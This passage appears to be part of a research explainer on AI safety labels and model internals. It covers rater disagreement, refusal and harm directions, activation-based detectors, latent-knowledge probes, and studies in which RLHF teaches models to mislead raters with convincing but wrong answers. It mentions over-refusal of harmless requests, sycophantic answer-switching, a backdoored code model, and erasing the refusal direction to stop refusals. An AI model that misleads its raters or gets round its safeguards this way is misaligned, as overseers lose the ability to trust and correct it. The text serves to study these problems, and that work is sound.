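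Oesterling and colleagues later tried to work out what each of the 123 raters had reacted to. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules about plain facts of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had marked replies unsafe that the experts had labelled safe. Some did so because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

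Raters who judged the user's words misunderstood the task, though understandably. The interface highlighted the chatbot's last turn, but Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as about "the conversation". Clearer instructions would help with this, but they would not settle whether kindly changing the subject is a good enough response to a user who insists that the Earth is flat. Millennial raters tended to call that response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Carelessness may also explain some of the differences, since the analysis seems to include 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work.

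More recent studies find the most disagreement over borderline requests. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 requests from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Raters disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm. Features of the request explained 27% of the variance in ratings, whereas the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% with interactions between those traits included. Men tended to give lower ratings than women, and people who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ones, but a person's group does little to predict how they will rate a given request. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier studies that similarly found individual rating habits and moral values to predict safety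 labels better than demographics do.

Replies are harder to judge than requests. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about whether 143 of 525 replies were harmful. Their average agreement was 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A further rater settled the disputes, calling 57 of the replies harmful and 86 safe, so one person decided more than a quarter of the final labels. Language models also disagree with one another. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10–20% of them.

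Some instructions settle part of the uncertainty with a rule. The guidelines for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for Southeast Asia, include "If the response refuses to answer the prompt, label it as safe." This is sensible for raters who have to decide quickly, but a model trained on such labels can get many of them right by recognising refusals, without assessing danger.

### A direction that controls refusal

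In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what makes a chat model refuse. They gave 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations at every layer and at several positions in the prompt, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on other requests. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one steered model refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

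That sounds like a judgement about yoga, and many researchers took the direction to represent harmfulness. But these models refuse nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones, so sorting requests by "harmful" produces almost the same two groups as sorting them by "refused". The direction could therefore represent either harmfulness or refusal, as with taste and sweetness in the first hundred dishes.

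### Where harm and refusal come apart

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They studied the activations of chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for each one from the text up to that point. Chat software adds fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the user's turn ends. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions: the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, including the fixed tokens. At both positions, the model has already processed the full request.

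At each position they found the centres of two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which centre the exceptions were closer to.

| Exception | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

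So the activations group by harm at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they group by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right-hand column can be read another way. The model may also group requests by harm at the end of the prompt, but misjudge the exceptions and therefore handle them wrongly.

To test this, they computed a direction at each position:

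v(harm) = average activation for harmful requests − average for harmless requests, at the end of the request

v(refusal) = average activation for refused requests − average for accepted requests, at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal vectors in Llama 2. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Yet adding either vector makes the models refuse harmless requests. This would happen if one vector made the request seem dangerous and the other simply triggered a refusal, but we can't confirm this from the refusals alone.

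### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Separating a model's judgement of harm from its habit of refusing requires a question to which the two lead to opposite answers. The test prompt describes what the user wants, asks whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Chat models often begin with "Certainly" when they comply, and "No" resembles a refusal. A vector that makes a request seem harmful should therefore push the model towards "Certainly".

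| What the user wants | Without steering | With the harm direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harm direction changes the answer as a judgement of danger would, but the refusal direction doesn't. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly" and left the answer about the bomb alone. Instead, the model answered "No" both times, even though that answer implies that making a bomb is harmless.

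This is good evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. It is weaker evidence that steering along it leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues infer this from the unchanged "No" about the cake, but a vector that promotes "No" would produce that answer even if the judgement had changed.

Commenting on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is still answering it, whereas a real refusal declines to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallower way, by eliciting words that models learned to use when refusing. They agreed that it would be worth finding out whether models represent declining to answer or only the wording. If they represent only the wording, we can infer little from the refusal to discuss yoga about how dangerous the model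 judged yoga to be.

### How well the separation holds up

The evidence above comes from only three fairly small chat models, but later work has added more. *HARC* (2026) finds the two directions in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. This helps explain how a model can detect harm in all its languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others. These studies do not show what happens in the largest commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

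However, a low cosine is weaker evidence of separate directions than it seems, because it depends on where the researcher takes the vectors. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B between a harm direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from a later position. The cosine was 0.977 when both came from the end of the request, but those two vectors came from overlapping sets of examples, so they were nearly the same by construction. Activations at the token where the models commit to a reply also vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at the tokens of the request in the models where Reblitz-Richardson reports both. With so few dimensions, a decision direction can overlap little with directions for content, so Reblitz-Richardson expects near-perpendicular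 vectors there.

The case for separation thus rests mainly on steering, and the follow-up steering results are mixed. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of the inverted-question test, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a Llama rerun that matched the strength of the push and added a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies and moved them towards "safe". The 23% result may therefore have come from pushing the model hard in any direction. The original results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 lacked the same control, so they are open to the same doubt.

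Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much a refusal depends on the model's judgement of right and wrong. The method takes two matched requests, copies part of the activation from one into the model's processing of the other, and measures how far the model's moral judgement and its refusal shift. In OLMo-3-7B, copying only the part along 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced a similar share of the effect on refusal, 33%. OLMo's refusals seem to respond to a narrow signal of harm and to depend little on most of what the model represents about morality.

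For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the equivalent figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so its refusals drew on moral content broadly. Deleting each model's refusal direction lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to 60% but barely affected OLMo's. The OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Still, the contrast between the models is a reason not to assume that harm and refusal are equally separate in every chat model.

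### Several harms and several refusals

"Harmfulness" may not be a single distinction either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. In an exploratory forum post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked the directions for seven harm categories through 39 stages of Olmo 3 7B's training. The directions never merged into one. Those for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to a general harm direction, and the one for privacy violations stayed furthest away. A developer who fits one "harmful" vector mostly to examples of violence may well miss privacy violations.

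The claim about refusal needs qualifying too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of incomplete questions, and of tasks that the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B the cosines between them were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest, which fits the earlier finding, since that compared only categories of risk. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese* (2026), had already found whole families of directions that can each bring about refusal.

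Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on *whether* a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed in how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or politely deflecting. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) took prompts about the model itself, which Gemma-2-9B refused, and added a vector computed from harmful and ordinary requests. The model still refused, but its use of words about unsafe content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while a random vector left the rate at about 1 to 2. A model's stated reason for refusing can therefore change without any change in the decision.

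### When the label says "harmful" and the model learns "refuse"

Because the two are separate, training on ratings about harm can change when a model refuses while barely changing how it represents harm. OLMo's developers publish versions from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could trace when each formed. The directions for moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, when the model had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to be a safe assistant. Later training rotated these directions by about 40 degrees but did not replace them. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest earlier counterpart. Zhao and colleagues found that further training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on their internal signal of harm.

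Suppose a developer trains a model on replies that raters labelled "harmful" or "harmless", and nearly every refusal is labelled "harmless". Refusing then becomes a stand-in for avoiding harm. This works well on dangerous requests, but nothing in the labels discourages the model from refusing harmless ones too. If someone asks how to kill a stalled computer program, the model may refuse because of the word "kill", even though its activations at the end of the request group that request with harmless ones. As with the sweet dishes, the remedy is to include examples that separate the two qualities, here harmless requests that sound alarming and for which a refusal is rated below an answer. Some preference datasets lack such examples, and some reward refusal where others penalise it.

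Looking at both the activations and the reply can show which problem a developer has.

| Model's error | Activation at the end of the request | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | With harmless requests | The habit of refusing is too broad |
| Refuses a harmless request | With harmful requests | The model overestimates the danger |
| Answers a harmful request | With harmful requests | Refusal does not follow the signal of harm |
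| Answers a harmful request | With harmless requests | The model misses the danger |

This diagnosis is only as reliable as the harm direction it uses, which is derived from someone's labels. When careful raters disagree about whether a request is harmful, we cannot tell from the table which row applies.

Two studies from 2026 test ways to correct the habit of refusing. Safety training usually shows a model answers that open with a stock sentence of refusal and continue with an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on these parts separately and found that dropping the stock sentence reduced false refusals without making the models less safe. We would expect this if models learn a form of words from the stock sentence and what to look for from the explanation. *HARC* trains a model so that its harm and refusal directions work together, which reportedly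 improves safety without loss of general ability. Tying refusal to the harm signal should help where the signal is right, but where it misses a category or reflects one group's view of harm, refusals will reproduce that error more consistently.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

If a model represents harm even when it answers wrongly, a safety filter could read that signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They report that it matches or beats Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content, and that it is particularly good at spotting harmless requests that the chat model wrongly refuses. On one group of adversarial prompts for Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector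 that combines probes from several layers. It outperformed open guard models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

Such detectors can also succeed for the wrong reason. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests did badly on requests unlike their training examples. On familiar data, simple methods that count short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. Controlled tests showed that the probes relied on trigger words and on the way people phrase instructions. SIREN generalised well to new benchmarks, which counts in its favour, but different benchmarks can share phrasing.

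Maruyama and Pace scored each direction by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Olmo 3 scored about 0.9 near the start of training, before it could have learned what harm is. When they had a language model paraphrase the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. They then used a set of requests from Wang, Wei and colleagues in which the harmless examples are harmful ones with only the dangerous content replaced. On those, the untrained network scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and the scores rose more steadily during training. A detector that passes this kind of test has to respond to the content of a request, because the two versions share almost everything else.

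## "True": statements that are correct and statements that people accept

Raters who disagree about "harmful" often hold different standards. They mostly share a standard for "true", but they can't always check whether a statement meets it. A rater who marks a statement "true" found it convincing. The statement is usually also correct, so the label fits both what is correct and what a person in the rater's position would believe. A model can match the labels by tracking either one.

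### A reporter that predicts the rater

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system runs the machinery that protects a diamond. The system includes a *predictor*, a network that takes a camera's view of the vault and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. Some plans would produce that video by swapping in a fake diamond or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly for such a plan, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere, although the video doesn't show it.

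The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, using scenes simple enough for them to judge. At least two reporters would fit those answers:

- The *direct translator* works out from the predictor's state where the diamond is and puts that into human terms.
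- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and answers with that.

People judge simple scenes correctly, so on those scenes a reporter that gives correct answers and one that gives the answers people would accept say the same things and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the viewer, which is when the developer needs the reporter.

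More labels of the same kind don't help. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled scenes, 20 of which fooled the raters. The direct translator matches 980 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. With 10,000 scenes of the same sort, the simulator's lead grows from 20 labels to 200. More careful raters would shrink the lead, but even with perfect labels on scenes that people can judge, the two would only tie.

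Christiano and colleagues therefore look at richer kinds of data. They treat the work as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case where it fails.

1. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other viewers, and then label the scene honestly. A reporter that copies an ordinary viewer would get these scenes wrong. But one that simulates an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right. It would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows.
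2. AI assistants could teach people that physics first. This extends what people can label, but the predictor may have picked up things in training that would take far more computing power to explain than they took to learn.
3. A search could find whatever picture of the world lets people predict the videos best, and people could adopt it. The best picture might have no place in it for "diamond" or "robber", and then nobody could use it to answer the question.

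In the last case, the predictor's terms differ from ours. If it stores what is at each point in space, a simple calculation can determine whether something is "inside the vault". If it stores something stranger, someone has to find out how its terms relate to ours, a task Christiano and colleagues call *ontology identification*.

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and makes training favor one reporter over the other. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, which should penalize a simulator that gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, then answers accordingly. Its answers vary even though it isn't translating anything.

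All of these are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels don't rule out a human simulator, not that training would produce one. They find it plausible at first sight that translation is easier to learn, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. Much depends on whether that is right, and a thought experiment can't settle it.

### Looking for truth without labels

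Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the raters. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, relies on logic: a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", writes it out once with each answer, and records the model's activation for both versions. One set of activations differs from the other simply because its texts all end in "Yes", so the method subtracts each set's average. It then trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss for one question is

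L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would give a loss of 0 under the first term but 0.25 under the second. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The formula uses no human labels. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers means "Yes", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate.

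The researchers tested six models on ten datasets and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of those datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. A method for reading the knowledge behind false output should stay accurate in this way, but the wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models.

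The weak point is the assumption that few properties other than truth satisfy the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the second term is also zero, and a probe that only detects whether the number of letters is even gets a perfect score.

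The proof covers only what the loss permits. A linear probe may be unable to express most such properties, and training might still favour truth among those it can. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS and two standard clustering methods fell to 50%. The clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

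Next they inserted a line stating the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, although this looks like a human simulator, the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give her view on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did relatively well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly stayed accurate.

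*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a hidden assumption that, once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS agreed closely with a method that takes the most prominent difference and ignores logical consistency. The consistency condition therefore seems to have had little effect on what CCS found.

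Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text can use the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. Labels at least rule out irrelevant features, such as whether a prompt contains the word "banana", and a probe trained on labels worked well in all of their experiments.

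### Probes trained on plain facts

Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on labelled statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and reported a direction for truth that carried over to other topics. But on undisputed statements, what is true and what people accept are the same, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two the direction tracks, a question Christiano and colleagues left open. Transfer to new kinds of statement is more informative, if wording can't explain it.

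*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well wording alone can separate true statements from false ones. Its baseline uses only short sequences of words, and is trained and tested on the same statements as the probe. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the baseline scored 0.49 and probes on two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.97, so the probes were clearly using something beyond wording. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the baseline scored 0.00, presumably because the wording that signals a true statement in one set signals a false one in the other. The smaller model's probe scored 0.07 on this test and the larger model's scored 0.55, so little of what either probe had learned carried over.

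Negation can also mislead a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about which country a city is in. They scored the probes by AUROC, the share of true–false pairs in which the probe ranks the true statement higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements from the fourth of 32 layers onward, but at layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same scores. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so a researcher who probes too early a layer can mistake association for truth.

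The same study found that probes can read truth only in much later layers when a statement requires arithmetic or counting, and that they transfer poorly as the number of steps grows. Telling the model to assess correctness also changes the direction that the probes find. The fitted truth direction therefore depends on the layer, the task and the prompt.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also studied lies in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and conduct that people generally consider ethical. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds, and to some earlier tests of deception in which models lied to achieve a goal. On two test sets, their probes and those from earlier work on detecting deception did barely better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

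One set contained answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. The researchers first asked a science question plainly, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched with cases where it kept its answer. This is a good way to test whether an answer is correct or merely accepted, because the user would accept the wrong answer, and the plain question shows what the model answers without pressure.

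In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. The probe should score near 0 if it detects literal truth, because it would rank these pairs backwards, and near 1 if it detects whether the model is doing what the user expects, while a score near 0.5 fits neither.

Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all the sets together did well on every set. The model therefore has directions that follow truth across all these cases, but training on one kind of statement doesn't pick them out. After removing these shared directions, they found others that worked for only one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest. So "true" seems to be only partly split, with one shared meaning and several local ones.

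The broad probe is still limited as a lie detector. It could recognise models giving in to users only after it had been given examples, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds of deception. Chat training seems to make detection harder. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the agreeing answers in two Llama models without chat training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

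### What raters accept

Developers who train on ratings depend on what raters believe, whatever a probe could read. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this in a formula. Suppose a person values an outcome by its features, and feature i is worth Rᵢ to them. Then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and rating = Σ εᵢRᵢ,

where λᵢ is how far the feature is present and εᵢ is how far the rater believes it is. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. For the feature "grasped", λ was 0 and ε was 1. A developer who knew what the raters believed could credit the approval to grasping and not to hovering. Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the person's values if the rater's beliefs vary enough across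 examples. The work is theoretical, and the hard part in practice is knowing ε.

Tone can affect ε. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied its role in human evaluations in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites them for the finding that people approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive. A model can state a wrong date as firmly as a right one.

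Wen and colleagues tested how training affects a model when its rewards reflect such weaknesses. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another of the same size to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one based on ratings of this task and one on general preferences from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

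Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
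|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly improved. After training, the story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it gave consistent arguments for wrong answers, where the earlier version had sometimes contradicted itself. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort.

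These results have a serious problem as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can only score how good an argument sounds.

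They repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which reward rises as accuracy falls, did not return. Part of the original effect may therefore have depended on the older model or on other details. The programming task had milder faults, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

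Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that many developers also have to shorten texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who lack the time to read it. The second point is a reasonable description of some rating work, but the original paper didn't mention the choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

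The ICLR Blogposts critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study, so the table still shows real mistakes that raters made about real outputs. The critique undermines the claim that normal training would cause those mistakes. The story experiments are better read as a pure case of plausibility standing in for truth, because the reward could follow plausibility but had no access to truth. Training produced plausibility. In a check by Wen and colleagues, training on actual correctness improved the answers and misled raters far less.

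### Separating truth from plausibility

As with taste and sweetness, a useful test set includes cases where truth and plausibility disagree. These four statements would do for a start:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Probe for truth | Probe for plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | Low | Low |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Low | High |
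| In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday | Yes | No | High | Low |

Only the last two rows distinguish the probes. The model must also judge such statements correctly when asked directly, since a probe can't detect knowledge that the model lacks. Someone must also have established the answers by a more reliable method than a quick look. Wen and colleagues could do this because other readers had answered the story questions without a time limit. Nobody has the answers for the vault's worst cases, so developers would have to trust that a probe that passes on checkable statements still tracks truth in those cases.

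In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built a large test set on this principle. They had language models play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as claims about the ether that supposedly carried light, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Because all 240 are false, a probe that detects only truth should score them alike.

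When Llama 3.3 70B played a character, the probe consistently favoured the falsehoods that the character would have believed. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, these falsehoods scored 0.43 after the researchers trained the model on the character's answers. Training accounted for only 0.05 of that, which suggests that most of the score was there beforehand. One explanation is that the probe gives intermediate scores to claims that many people once believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

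Still, the probe's score was far from a simple measure of what the model would say. The trained model spoke convincingly in character but stood by the false claims only 14% of the time when challenged. More thorough character training raised that to 62%, while the probe's score rose by only 0.12.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when triggered. On their own model, the probe did little better than guessing. Their model's training may have produced a kind of error that the probe's examples didn't cover, or the model may have had no internal signal of error for the probe to detect.

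In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B feed a probe's score and which feed the next word, then switched off those that fed only the probe. The toxicity score fell from 103 to 41, and the next word never changed. The truthfulness score fell only from 42 to 30, and the next word changed in a quarter of cases. Switching off features that fed both cut the truthfulness score to 3 and changed the next word in two-thirds of cases. In this small model, whatever the truthfulness probe measures seems hard to separate from what determines the next word.

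Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their directions and compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by about 5% on average. The general direction, which was the best probe across kinds of statement, lowered the ratio by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with the difference between holding firm and giving in to a user, and that a direction may be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't rely on it.

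Neither experiment directly compares truth with plausibility. A researcher could do so by adapting the inverted question that Zhao and colleagues used for harm. They could give a model the claim about the Great Wall and ask separately whether it is true and whether most people would believe it. Adding a direction for truth should change only the first answer, and adding a direction for plausibility should change only the second.

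## "Enthusiastic" and "witty": what a model does when given the word

A probe for "true" looks for a match to the word in a model's activations, which most users never see. They type a word into a prompt and read the output, so what matters to them is how the word changes the output. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) calls this the model's *operational semantics* for the word. If adding "enthusiastic" to "write an article about cats" produced more exclamation marks and a few invented facts, both would be part of the word's operational semantics, even if the user didn't want the invented facts.

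Jones and colleagues developed TED (*thesaurus error detector*) to find such effects. It builds one thesaurus from a model's behaviour and another from people's expectations, then looks for pairs of words on which the two conflict. People only have to compare words, which takes less effort than reading outputs and may work better when the flaws in each output are subtle.

### A thesaurus built from gradients

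To build the model's thesaurus, the researchers turn the effect of each word into a vector. For "witty", the procedure runs like this:

1. The model answers 100 ethical questions, such as why it is okay for a company to test its products on animals.
2. The model edits each answer to be wittier.
3. The researchers remove the word from the editing prompt, leaving only "Edit RESPONSE", and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the witty version from that.
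4. They calculate how this likelihood would change if the vector for the token "Edit" changed slightly.
5. They average the results over the 100 answers.

In symbols, the vector for a word w is

v(w) = average of ∇ₕ log p(o_w | x)

where x is the prompt without the word, o_w is the output that the model wrote with it, and h is the vector that represents one token of x. The gradient gives the direction in which moving h raises the log-likelihood of the witty answer fastest. Moving h that way should have roughly the same effect as adding "witty" to the prompt. This is only an approximation, because a gradient describes tiny changes and adding a word may be a large one. Nobody has to label anything, since the model supplies both the outputs and their probabilities.

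TED compares words by the cosine of their vectors. In an invented example where "witty" has the vector (3, 4) and "harassing" has (4, 3), each vector has length 5 and the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The thesaurus lists two words as similar if their cosine reaches an upper threshold, dissimilar if it falls below a lower one, and neutral otherwise. The study covered two small open models, with thresholds of 0.93 and −0.1 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.98 and −0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The two words in the example would therefore be similar for Mistral and neutral for Llama.

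The researchers chose the most extreme thresholds that still left some pairs. The upper thresholds ended up very high, which suggests that many words have similar vectors, perhaps because any edit changes an answer in some of the same ways.

### What people expect

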